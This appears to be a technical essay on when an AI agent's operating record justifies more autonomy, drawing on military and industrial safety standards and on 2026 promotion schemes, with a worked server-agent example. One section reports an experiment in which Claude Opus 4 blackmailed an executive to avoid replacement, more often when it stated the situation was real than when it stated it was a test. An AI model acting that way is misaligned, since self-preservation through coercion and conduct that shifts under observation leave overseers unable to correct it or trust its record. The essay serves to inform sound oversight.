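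A program does have a failure rate for a given mix of tasks, so the claim that past data can't supply one is too strong. But knowing the rate wouldn't change the control category, which depends on whether anyone or anything can stop a mistake. If nothing can stop a bad deletion, the deletion function is in category 1 even if it goes wrong only once in a million times.

Severity, the other input, depends on what a mishap *could* cause. A log that contains only $5,000 losses doesn't show that a $2 million loss is impossible. A clean record therefore can't qualify software for a less demanding category or index. The company has to change the design instead, for example by adding the holding area for deleted files. If the company alters the matrix, the standard's guidance is that the new version should require at least as much analysis and testing as the original.

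The same guidance rates a software defect by the number of independent safeguards left between it and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A human action can count as a safeguard. If a defect made the server agent propose a ruinous deletion, the reviewer and the automatic block would be two safeguards, so the risk would be Medium. Removing the reviewer's approval step would leave one and raise the risk to Serious, however long the agent had run without trouble. These ratings assume that the safeguards work.

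### Reused software and reports from the field

The standard's definition of software includes reused code and commercial products, so engineers assess them with the same matrix as new code, however old they are. If an old function becomes part of a larger network of systems, engineers should reassess its control category where it connects to the others, because an output that was harmless in the old system may trigger something dangerous in the new one.

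Index 1 requires code analysis, which is difficult for commercial products because the vendor may refuse to show the code. The guidance suggests testing the product's inputs and outputs, which a buyer can do without the code. These tests don't complete the missing analysis, so the programme manager would still have to get it done or prepare a formal risk assessment for the official with the authority to accept a High risk. A company whose agent runs on a closed AI model is in the same position. If the agent's deletion function is at index 1, the vendor's millions of trouble-free sessions don't remove the need for code analysis, but a redesign that moved the function to a less critical index would.

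Field data do affect the risk level of the hazard as a whole. Once a system is in service, mishap reports, user feedback and experience with similar systems may show that a known risk is higher or lower than estimated, and the responsible official must then accept the revised risk. The company could therefore lower its estimate of the risk of a database outage after six months without incident, but the patching function would stay at index 3 and need the same analysis as before.

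Even the risk estimate depends on whether outages are counted per change or per year. Suppose the owner has counted serious outages from every cause over the 19,400 changes and found none, which supports a claim of no more than 1.5 in 10,000 changes. Under the standard's example thresholds, a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 is "Remote", and a Remote mishap of Critical severity is a Medium risk. But at the same rate the company could have six outages a year, which is "Frequent" when counted per year and makes the risk High. The standard allows different units but requires the programme to document its numerical definitions. A company that chose the unit after seeing the log could pick the one that gave the risk level it wanted.

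Reports from the field also help engineers find hazards they had missed. If the contract includes an optional task for this, the contractor must review every deficiency report for new hazards or changed risks and study mishaps on similar systems. A deficiency report doesn't have to involve harm, so the server agent's one unapproved restart would qualify. The JS-SSA implementation guide also includes a continuing search for hazards, failure modes and causes that arise from changes or operational use.

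These rules may change. In October 2024, two Pentagon officials reported in slides titled *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The group was still considering whether to revise it or adopt civilian standards.

### The British safety case

British practice puts more weight on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), known as Defence Standard 00-55 Issue 2, replaced an interim issue of April 1991. It covered only software, but evidence from the software's development contributed to the safety case for the whole system. The catalogue entry *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT1)/2(1997)* (1997) lists a clause on previously developed software and another on software in service among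 the standard's contents.

Later proposed rules for military aircraft indicate what could qualify old software for a new use. A notice of proposed amendment from the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2015) would have let suppliers keep using 00-55 Issue 2 for legacy software if they had developed it under that issue and it still met the requirements. The software would also have needed an auditable safety case under Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4. The proposal included no number of trouble-free flying hours that could substitute for compliance.

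The July 2021 issue of 00-55 has a wider title, covering "programmable elements" in defence systems. Its companion, 00-56, covers the safety of the whole product, service or system. The guidance to 00-56 in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) divides the requirements into safety management, safety engineering and safety in service. Safety management always applies, and the contract determines whether the other two do. Contractors must keep the evidence behind a safety case so that others can audit it.

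The Ministry of Defence says that a supplier can foresee some hazards, such as hands caught in a winch, while others depend on how the armed forces use the product. Whoever combines products into a larger system therefore needs to know how each one can fail and the limits on its use. An operating record could be useful evidence, but anyone relying on it would still have to explain how the old use relates to the new one. For example, the server agent's vendor might have records from thousands of other companies, but those records wouldn't show whether this company's backups work.

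British policy also requires the ministry to reduce risks to life until they are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". A good service record therefore isn't enough if a cheap precaution would still reduce the risk.

The same reasoning applies to the server company's financial risks. Its log contains about 155 irreversible actions in six months, or 310 a year. Suppose the owner knew that one in 10,000 would cause a $2 million loss. The expected loss would be $62,000 a year. If a holding area for deleted files cost $5,000 a year and prevented most of that loss, she ought to add it, even though a typical year would have no bad deletions.

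### "Proven in use" in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 gives service history a more definite role. It assigns each safety function, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The level depends on how much the function has to reduce the plant's risk, and it limits how often the function may fail dangerously. Developers normally justify a claim to a level by using the methods the standard prescribes for it. A supplier of existing software can instead argue that the software is "proven in use", which Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* calls Route 2S.

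Under the standard's 2010 edition, software can count as proven in use only if its function is restricted and clearly specified. Documents must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the level claimed. The evidence must come from a specific configuration used in conditions the same as, or sufficiently close to, the new ones, and the supplier must analyse any difference. An agent that takes any request in plain English would probably fail the first requirement, because nobody can fully specify what it does. A fixed command that restarts one named machine is more likely to meet it.

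Annex D in Part 7 of the 2010 edition gives the length of a failure-free record for each level. The figures below follow the copy that Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce, with one correction:

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% / 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% / 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
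| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

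Their copy of the table lists 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99 per cent confidence. That must be a misprint, since higher confidence can't require fewer hours, and the rest of the column implies 4.6 million.

The figures come from the formula for a clean record, with a numerator of 3 for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 for 99 per cent. The annex applies the formula to the strictest failure rate in each band. For SIL 2, that rate is 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean demands to support at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 100, the band's upper limit, would take only 300. The annex therefore requires ten times the minimum record needed to place the software in the band.

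The demand columns are for functions that rarely have to act, which IEC 61508 defines as no more than once a year. A plant whose emergency shutdown acts once a year would need 300 years to collect the 300 demands required for SIL 1, while a hundred plants using the same system in similar conditions would need three years. The hours columns are for functions that act more often or run continuously.

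Choosing the wrong column could make the server agent look far better than it is. Its 19,400 clean changes exceed the 3,000 demands listed for SIL 2. But it makes about 106 changes a day, so the hours columns would apply, and even six months of continuous running is only about 4,400 hours, or 0.15 per cent of the SIL 1 figure. Strictly, the agent shouldn't have a SIL, because these levels are for functions that keep something safe. The company would instead apply one to the automatic block on destructive commands, and the block's record would have to show what happened when dangerous commands reached it.

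Annex D is informative, meaning it gives guidance that nobody has to follow to comply with the standard. Software that reaches one of the annex's figures must still meet the conditions on function, configuration and past use to count as proven in use.

Daniels and Tudor give an example of a fault that a long service history can fail to reveal. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020, it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. If 86 sites had installed it on the same date, their combined record would have passed 3 million hours, enough for SIL 1 at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation treats the sites as independent, but all 86 copies would have failed together because the fault depends on the date.

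Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any failure. This is stricter than the mathematics requires, but it makes sense for Annex D because its table covers only failure-free operation. They would also restart the count after any software change, unless someone can show that the earlier data still apply.

The conditions for treating software as "proven in use" under IEC 61508 have been in dispute for some time. In 2013, engineers discussed revising them in a mailing-list thread titled *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*. In 2016 the IEC, the international body that publishes the standard, issued a separate technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, on reusing existing software in safety functions.

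Proven-in-use status changes the evidence a supplier can offer for a safety integrity level (SIL), but it doesn't lower the level. A record of how often the function has to act can change the level itself. Suppose a plant's designers expect to need the emergency shutdown once in ten years and can tolerate one accident in 500 years. The shutdown may fail once in 50 demands, which is SIL 1. If the plant's log shows that the shutdown acts every year, it may fail only once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2. The required level rises even though the shutdown has worked every time. If demands were rarer than expected, the same calculation could lower the level.

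### The US test guidance of 2025

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing military systems that act physically in the world with little or no human control, so a server agent is outside its scope. The guidebook isn't a directive and doesn't replace the software grades in *MIL-STD-882E*.

It treats testing as a process that continues through operation and maintenance after the military has accepted a system. Testers should combine evidence from successive rounds and keep checking whether the system still deserves trust. One reason is that an AI component whose workings they can't inspect may behave in unknown ways in scenarios they haven't tested. Operation can provide evidence from some of those scenarios, but even a long service record may cover mostly the same few situations.

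The Department of Defense also recommends assurance cases, which resemble the British safety case, and certification by task. Certification by task could let the server company's agent restart machines on its own while people still approved its deletions. The department notes that removing a human operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. If the owner drops the approval step, she can't count on her reviewers to catch what the tests missed.

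### What each standard accepts

| Standard | What an operating record is for | Can it relax the grade? | Can it tighten the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E*, software index | Checking whether people and safeguards have the control claimed for them | No, this takes a design change | Yes, if the control turns out to be missing |
| *MIL-STD-882E*, risk level of a hazard | Revising the estimated likelihood of a mishap | Yes, but the software needs the same analysis and testing | Yes |
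| Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56 | Supporting a safety case for a particular use | Only as part of a wider argument | Yes, if an incident undermines the argument |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Replacing development evidence for existing software | No, the required level stays the same | No, but a dangerous failure can defeat the claim to meet the level |
| IEC 61508, record of demands | Checking how often a safety function has to act | Yes, if demands are rarer than expected | Yes, if they are more frequent |
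| US guidebook of 2025 | Adding to test evidence throughout a system's life | It sets no grade, but the evidence could support certification for more tasks | It sets no grade, but the evidence could count against a certification |

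## Does a record still count after the model, the task or the supervision changes?

Under the standards that give credit for service history, the software should be the same and its use sufficiently similar. An agent's owner can rarely meet that condition for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and plans to remove it from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, on 14 October, 174 days later. If the server agent had run on GPT-5.5 in Codex for all 174 days, it would have made about 18,500 changes at its usual pace. If none had failed, that record would support a claim of no more than 1.6 failures per 10,000 changes. Supporting a claim of 1 per 10,000 would take nine months of changes without a failure, and OpenAI would have removed the model by then.

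Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update, equipment change or expansion of the operating area can make past data less predictive.

### Which changes should restart the clock?

Aviation's rule of rechecking whatever a modification could affect works when engineers can trace the change through the code. Nobody can do this for a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but an agent has other parts, and the owner can often tell which functions a change to them touches. A workable rule is to restart the clock for every function that the change could make worse:

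| What changes | Example | Whose record restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new model | Every function |
| Instructions | A skill file now tells the agent not to ask for confirmation | Every function that uses the file |
| Tools | The agent gains a command that resizes disks | Any function that can use the command |
| Memory | Somebody deletes the agent's notes about the servers | Functions that relied on the notes |
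| Surrounding software | A new version of the automatic block | Functions that the block protects |

An agent that keeps notes between sessions changes a little in every session, so if each change restarted its service record, no record would build up. It seems more sensible to treat ordinary note-taking as part of the system, and to restart the record only when somebody wipes the notes, imports another agent's notes or changes what the agent may store.

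Under the rule, even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would restart the service record. The company could instead give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare their proposals. If all 300 pairs of proposals matched, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the edit alters no more than 1 per cent of proposals. This test would detect a large change, but not one that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks.

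Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible exception. If a simple safety subsystem that doesn't learn keeps a car's failure rate low, an assessor might treat the rate as constant while the parts that learn evolve. They would still assume that a thoroughly retrained component or a new software architecture changes the failure rate.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Restarting the record from zero after a change discards evidence that probably has some relevance. Guidelines on "proven in use" arguments allow suppliers to use this evidence, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou notes that the guidelines don't specify how much weight it deserves, which risks over-optimistic claims (*A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, 2024).

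Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much weight the earlier record should carry when the system has never failed, before or after the change. The assessor states how sure she is that each version meets its design goal, and how sure she is that the change did no harm. The result depends heavily on exactly what "did no harm" means.

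Suppose the server agent's owner knows that in 90 out of 100 replacements of one agent by another, the new agent was at least as safe as the old one. That rate may not hold when the old agent was exceptionally good, because the ten less safe replacements could all have followed such agents. A very long clean record suggests that the old agent was exceptionally good, so it can make a less safe replacement seem more likely. In one example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls.

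They avoid this result with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement", under which the assessor is, say, 90 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old version's failure rate was. The assumption suits a company that keeps the old system and adds an independent monitor, because any input that makes the new arrangement fail would also have made the old one fail.

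Under this assumption, further clean operation of the old version never lowers confidence in the new one, but it does reach a limit. Let φ be the assessor's confidence in the improvement, *g* the design goal and *p* the failure rate she wants to claim. With an unlimited clean record for the old version and *n* clean changes by the new one, her confidence is at least

φ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [φ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

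This is the formula the owner used for a single version, with φ in place of her belief that the agent meets its goal. Before the new version has made any changes, the formula gives φ, so if she is 90 per cent sure of the improvement, no amount of history from the old version can guarantee her more than 90 per cent confidence on the new version's first day.

The old version's record can still greatly reduce the number of clean changes she needs from the new one. Suppose she is only 50 per cent sure that either version meets the goal of 1 failure in 100,000, and wants 95 per cent confidence that the new one fails less than once in 10,000. From the new version's record alone, she would need 32,700 clean changes, or ten months. With 90 per cent confidence in the improvement and an unlimited old record, she would need 8,300, or 11 weeks. Her old record has only 19,400 changes, so she would need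 more than 8,300.

*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extends the approach to systems that may have no design faults. For these systems too, the old evidence can contribute most while the new version has little operating history.

Adding a holding area for deleted files would fit the stronger assumption well, but replacing the model probably wouldn't. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues have in mind an analysis of both designs that proves the new one safer, barring errors in the analysis, and no such analysis exists for two sets of weights. They also point out that a developer may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which doesn't imply better safety. Likewise, a model with higher benchmark scores isn't necessarily safer. They leave sequences of several changes to future work, so their argument doesn't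 yet cover a company on its third model in a year.

Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions about self-driving cars on a projection that human drivers will keep taking over less often. The owner would be relying on the same kind of projection if they argued that each new model has needed fewer interventions than the last.

### Extending operation in stages

A company can also limit how much it claims at any one time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much further operation a clean record supports at a chosen level of confidence, an amount they call the confidence horizon. As the system runs without a mishap, the horizon grows, and the operator can justify the next stage.

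The calculation starts from the assessor's prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. To be 95 per cent confident of no mishap over five times as much operation as the system has already completed, she must have started out 92 per cent sure that it had no such fault. The required prior falls to 82 per cent for an equal amount of further operation and to 50 per cent for a fifth as much. After the server agent's 19,400 clean changes, an owner who began 92 per cent sure can be 95 per cent confident of no mishap over the next 97,000 changes, or 30 months, while one who began 50 per cent sure can be that confident for only about 3,900 changes, or five weeks.

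The horizon is an amount of operation, so expanding the service uses it up faster. Ten copies of the agent would make 97,000 changes in three months. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap, and the horizon is five times that past operation. With five vehicles, the horizon would last ten more years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, it lasts only ten months. If the operator adds three a month instead of ten for the first year, it lasts 15.4 months.

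The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single mishap removes all the confidence gained. It also needs a substantial prior belief that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues find this belief plausible for a very simple safety monitor, but not generally for control functions that depend on machine learning. The owner could perhaps hold it about the holding area, but hardly about the language model.

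If the system is very good but not perfect, the calculation still works approximately over short periods. An agent that fails once in 100,000 changes has a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next 1,000, which the owner can nearly ignore. Its chance of failing in the next 97,000 is 62 per cent, so she can't use the 30-month horizon for the agent itself. She could justify stages of perhaps 1,000 changes, as long as the model stays the same during each stage.

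For frequently updated vehicles, Bishop and colleagues would count operation from before the updates if someone convincingly showed that no update had reduced safety. They haven't yet combined their method with the formulas for changes.

### Promotion brings harder tasks

Even if the model stays the same, raising an agent's autonomy level is likely to change the work it is given. An engineer who has to approve every command has a reason to give the agent short jobs. Once she no longer has to, she can give it a database migration that runs all night. Anthropic's data on API calls fit this pattern, since people were involved less often in complex tasks than in simple ones. The decision that the record was meant to support therefore changes the operational profile.

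Suppose 5 per cent of the 19,400 changes, or 970, came from complex tasks, and that this share rises to 40 per cent after promotion. No change has failed so far, but all the risk could still lie in the complex work, where the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/970, or about 31 in 10,000. The overall bound would then rise eightfold, in line with the share of complex work, from 1.5 to about 12 in 10,000 (0.4 × 31). At those bounds, serious failures would rise from 6 to 48 a year.

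The owner can do this calculation before she decides, using the mix of tasks she expects afterwards. It can't help with kinds of task missing from the log. Bishop and colleagues give the example of using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and add that one test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. If the agent has only ever worked during office hours, its record is little evidence of how it will perform at night, when backups are running and nobody is there to answer a question.

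A shift to easier work is less of a problem. If the company moved the agent from live servers to test machines, where the same mistakes do less harm, the old record would overstate the danger, so relying on it would be cautious.

### What a supervised record says about the agent alone

The company's log shows only the failures that got past the reviewers. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the agent's dangerous proposals, then

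failure rate without review ≈ observed failure rate / (1 − *c*).

Applying this to the bound of 1.5 in 10,000 gives very different results for different reviewers:

| Reviewers' catch rate | Bound without review, per 10,000 | Serious failures a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 1.8 | 7 |
| 59.6%, as in Yan's study | 3.8 | 15 |
| 90% | 15 | 60 |
| 99% | 155 | 600 |

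The better the reviewers are, the weaker a clean record is as evidence about the agent alone. With perfect reviewers, the log would look the same whether the agent made one ruinous proposal a year or ten a day. With very poor reviewers, the record is close to what the agent would produce unsupervised, and removing the approval step adds little risk. But an owner who argues this also admits that the step gave hardly any protection, which should already have led to a stricter assurance grade.

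The correction also reverses which catch rate is the cautious one to assume. The owner should assume that her reviewers catch little when she judges how safe the agent is with review, and that they catch a lot when she judges how safe it would be without them. If a seeded test puts their catch rate between 78 and 97 per cent, the bound without review runs from 7 to about 50 in 10,000, and she should plan for 50.

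If other safeguards stay in place, *c* should be the reviewers' catch rate on the dangerous proposals that those safeguards would miss. Anthropic's testers caught only 5 per cent of the dangerous proposals that its automated check missed. At that rate, the bound would rise only to 1.6 in 10,000.

The owner can avoid much of this guesswork by examining the 600 refused proposals, which must include any dangerous proposal that the reviewers caught. An engineer can run each one on a copy of the server, although Salako and Muhammad warn that such a reconstruction may not be definitive.

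If none of the 600 refused proposals is dangerous, none of the agent's 20,000 proposals did serious harm or would have done, and the bound of 1.5 in 10,000 applies without correction. If 12 are dangerous, the agent made dangerous proposals at a rate of at least 6 in 10,000, four times the bound that its clean record seemed to support. Refusals don't capture all the help that people gave, because a reviewer may also have prevented a failure by correcting a command before approving it or by answering the agent's question in time.

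### A better agent can make its reviewer worse

The catch rate depends on the agent as well as on the reviewer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor, which didn't learn, used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the same runs with the monitor on to see which crashes it prevented.

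In the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles, the results for two of the versions were:

| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training made the network's own driving 26 per cent safer, but the network and monitor together crashed 18 per cent more often than before. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. An assessor who applied the monitor's catch rate from the second stage to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

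Terrosi and colleagues present this result only as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common, and their car was unrealistically unsafe at every stage. The result still undermines the assumption that an unchanged safeguard gives unchanged protection, and the exception that Zhao and colleagues suggest partly depends on that assumption. If the server company installs a better model, the obvious mistakes may disappear while the plausible-looking ones remain, so a catch rate measured on the old model's mistakes may be far too high. The company should then repeat its seeded test using the kinds of mistakes that the new model makes.

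### Behaviour under observation

Dividing by 1 − *c* also assumes that the agent would propose the same changes if nobody reviewed them. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this. In their experiment, Claude Opus 4 managed e-mail at an invented company, and the e-mails showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

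The scenario was contrived, and the comparison grouped runs by the belief the model stated, so it doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an agent will behave the same way outside a test it can recognise. The agent is most likely to recognise the replays and seeded tasks on copies of servers, because a copy may lack the traffic and recent files of a live machine. An ordinary log is better evidence in this respect because it records real work, but an agent that has to wait for approval before every change still has plenty of signs that somebody is watching.

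The corrected rate could be lower or higher than the true unsupervised rate. It would be too low if the agent takes more care under review. But the agent might take less care under review, because its instructions mention that a person will check the result. Analyzing the 19,400 approved changes can't settle this, since they all ran under review.

The company can collect the missing evidence by letting the agent make easily reversible changes without prior review. For example, it could truthfully tell the agent that nobody will review certain restarts beforehand, and have engineers inspect them afterwards. Suppose the engineers find 30 unnecessary restarts among 1,500 made without prior review, and 15 among 1,500 that the agent proposed under review, including any that reviewers refused. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 30, so it would suggest that the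 agent behaves differently when it expects a check. The 1,500 restarts without prior review would also begin an unsupervised record. If none caused a serious failure, they would support a claim that the agent's restarts cause serious failures no more than 1 time in 500, but they would not support claims about other kinds of change.

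## How do published schemes for AI agents decide on promotion and demotion?

Once the server company has a record of restarts made without prior review, it needs a rule for deciding when that record justifies a higher autonomy level. Five schemes published in 2026 offer such rules. Only one has, by its author's account, been used in real operations.

### What the levels allow

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a four-tier framework for teams that share their work with AI. At tier 1, a person does the work with the AI's help. At tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards. At tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits.

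*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level for each skill. The agent starts by observing, then writes drafts that stay isolated, then proposes outputs that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone under monitoring. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a cloud provider's network, with a level for each category of incident. The levels are giving advice (0), acting after approval (1), acting with later review (2), acting without human involvement (3) and revising their own procedures (4).

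Khan and K S propose five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code (L0) to merging and deploying it unattended (L4). *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives an agent a set of separate limits instead of a single level, covering its actions, the resources it may touch, the money at stake, the approvals it needs and so on. Software can raise or lower each limit, but cannot raise it above a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for.

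All of these schemes grade autonomy, but Bara also factors possible harm into the tier. A well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI has a mature record can reach tier 4 if an error would do little harm, but only tier 3 if the harm would be moderate and tier 2 if it would be severe. The server agent's deletions could cost $2 million, so they would stay under full review no matter how good their record was.

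### What earns a promotion

Bara counts a team's regular planning cycles, which last two weeks in his example. He recommends at least three cycles before moving from tier 1 to tier 2, five before tier 3 and eight before tier 4. The error rate must also be below a threshold for the tier, though he doesn't give a number, and there must be no critical error in the period. Whoever is responsible for checking must confirm that the team can staff the next tier's checks.

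Weber and Taneja use a formula. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculate a correction rate for each:

ρ = outputs that a person corrected / outputs in the window.

The agent moves up a level only if all of the following hold:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If a validated automatic quality score exists, a set share of the outputs reaches a set score.
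- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The formula applies to every move except the one from observing to isolated drafts, which needs only the authorisation. The window size and the limits have no published values.

An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago fails the requirement for improvement, because it can't do better than zero. With windows of 50 outputs, an agent that needs corrections on a steady 2 per cent of them would pass about 35 per cent of the time by chance.

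An agent can also satisfy the formula because its reviewer is losing interest. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its outputs throughout, and the reviewer corrects eight in ten of them at first but only two in ten three windows later. The correction rate falls from 8 to 2 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the agent now meets both conditions on corrections without having improved. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low rate may come from careless reviewing, and they recommend periodic seeded checks. But the formula has no term for the results of those checks, so they affect the promotion only if the person who authorises it asks for them.

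Malik requires good results on five measures at once, sustained over a minimum period:

- the share of incidents that the agents resolve correctly without help
- the average time to a verified resolution
- the share of actions that were unnecessary or wrong
- the frequency of automatic rollbacks, which undo a failed repair
- the rate at which people override the agents, although an override may be precautionary

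Using several measures helps because an agent that saved time by skipping diagnosis would probably cause more rollbacks. He doesn't state the thresholds or the length of the period.

Khan and K S's scheme depends on whether the agent's work was checked. At L2, the agent may hand back edits without approval of each step, and people review only work that lacks proof or has failed a check. To reach L2, every claim of completion must be backed by a check or carry a warning, and the share of coding episodes that end unchecked must be below a target. L3 lets several agents build on one another's work, and the proposed target is proof for at least 95 per cent of the to-do items that the agent marks as completed. In their 45 real sessions, only 136 of 322 such items (42.2 per cent) were checked after the edit and before the agent marked them as completed. L4 adds tasks with hidden tests that establish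 whether the work is correct.

Shajari starts a step earlier, with which evidence may count at all:

usable evidence = evidence that is valid now *and* applicable to the present situation.

A test report is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. If the server company replaces the agent's model, the old log is still authentic, but it may no longer apply to the agent now running. Usable evidence supports claims, such as "this agent installs patches reliably", and people write the policy that turns supported claims into limits.

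The promotion rule compares the requests that the limits allow before and after a change:

if (requests allowed after) \ (requests allowed before) is not empty, the promotion conditions must hold.

The backslash means "leaving out", so the expression lists the requests that are newly allowed. If the server agent lost the right to delete files and gained the right to resize disks, its level on a simple ladder might not change, but under this rule the company would have to justify the new right. Each policy defines its own conditions. Shajari suggests minimum observation periods, varied sources, stress tests, staged limits on value and human approval, but gives no numbers. Meeting the conditions makes a promotion possible but doesn't guarantee it.

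### What triggers a demotion

| Scheme | Who or what decides on promotion | What triggers demotion | What its author tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara | The team, at its regular review | A critical error, an error rate over the threshold for two cycles running, or too few people to do the checks | An invented example |
| Weber and Taneja | A person, once the formula is satisfied | A correction rate above a limit, or too much uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs | A small test of output quality, with no promotions |
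| Malik | The system, automatically | Too many failures in one category, or a general rise in failures, which can return the whole system to giving advice | A production network, over several months |
| Khan and K S | A scorecard for each class of task | A repeated test or live evidence that pushes a measure past its threshold | The log analysis on 45 real sessions, but not the levels |
| Shajari | Software that applies a policy written by people | Evidence that expires, stops applying or meets contrary evidence | Simulated trading, with reductions and recoveries only |

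Bara deliberately makes demotion quicker than promotion, and any team member can trigger it without approval. His third trigger for demotion is unusual because the agent can lose its tier without doing anything wrong. If two of the server company's three reviewers are ill, the full review that tier 2 assumes may not happen, and the tier would then no longer describe how the agent is supervised.

The trigger in *The Digital Apprentice* is weakest at the top level, where the company would need it most, because people there step in only for exceptions and so correct far fewer of the mistakes. Suppose that before promotion the agent made mistakes in 2 per cent of its outputs and reviewers corrected them all. If its mistakes later rise to 10 per cent but people notice only one in ten, the correction rate halves to 1 per cent, and the agent appears to have improved even though it makes mistakes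 five times as often. The separate check for unfamiliar inputs might catch the decline, but only if unfamiliar inputs caused it.

A demotion must also apply to actions already waiting to run. Shajari numbers each state of an agent's authority and attaches that number to every permission issued under it. If the server agent has 40 approved patches in a queue when the company lowers its level, the number changes and the system refuses all 40 until a person or system authorises them again. Without such a mechanism, the agent could keep acting on permissions from its old level for hours, much as the Agno framework completed bank transfers after users had withdrawn their approval.

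### Results so far

Malik, who works on networking for Microsoft's cloud service Azure, reports that the agents resolved more than 90 per cent of incidents of well-understood kinds without help, taking minutes when people had taken hours. In under 5 per cent of cases they acted when no action was needed, and none of these mistakes affected customers. He also reports no critical incidents.

These are the only results from real operations, but they don't include the number of incidents, so readers can't calculate a failure bound from the absence of critical ones. The results also describe the whole system, which limits how many devices one action can affect and reverses repairs that fail. Malik doesn't report the number of promotions or demotions, or how any agent performed just after a promotion, so it's unclear whether the promotion rule worked well or the other safeguards made its errors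 harmless.

Shajari tested a simulated trading agent that was allowed, on evidence from normal markets, to place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the simulated market became abnormal, the software controlling the agent's authority withdrew live trading, cut the order limit to $1,000 and required human approval. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. The agent itself stayed the same throughout. In another test with the same evidence, a policy that accepted more risk still allowed live trading, with a $5,000 limit, so the size of the demotion depended on the policy writer's choices as well as on the evidence. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect on authority, as intended. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses, and Shajari acknowledges that nobody has tested step-by-step promotion.

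The trial by Weber and Taneja used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and an AI model scored the outputs. After the system had learned a professional's methods, the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and recovered when the system switched techniques. Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals, and their trial did not test whether the formula promotes the right agents.

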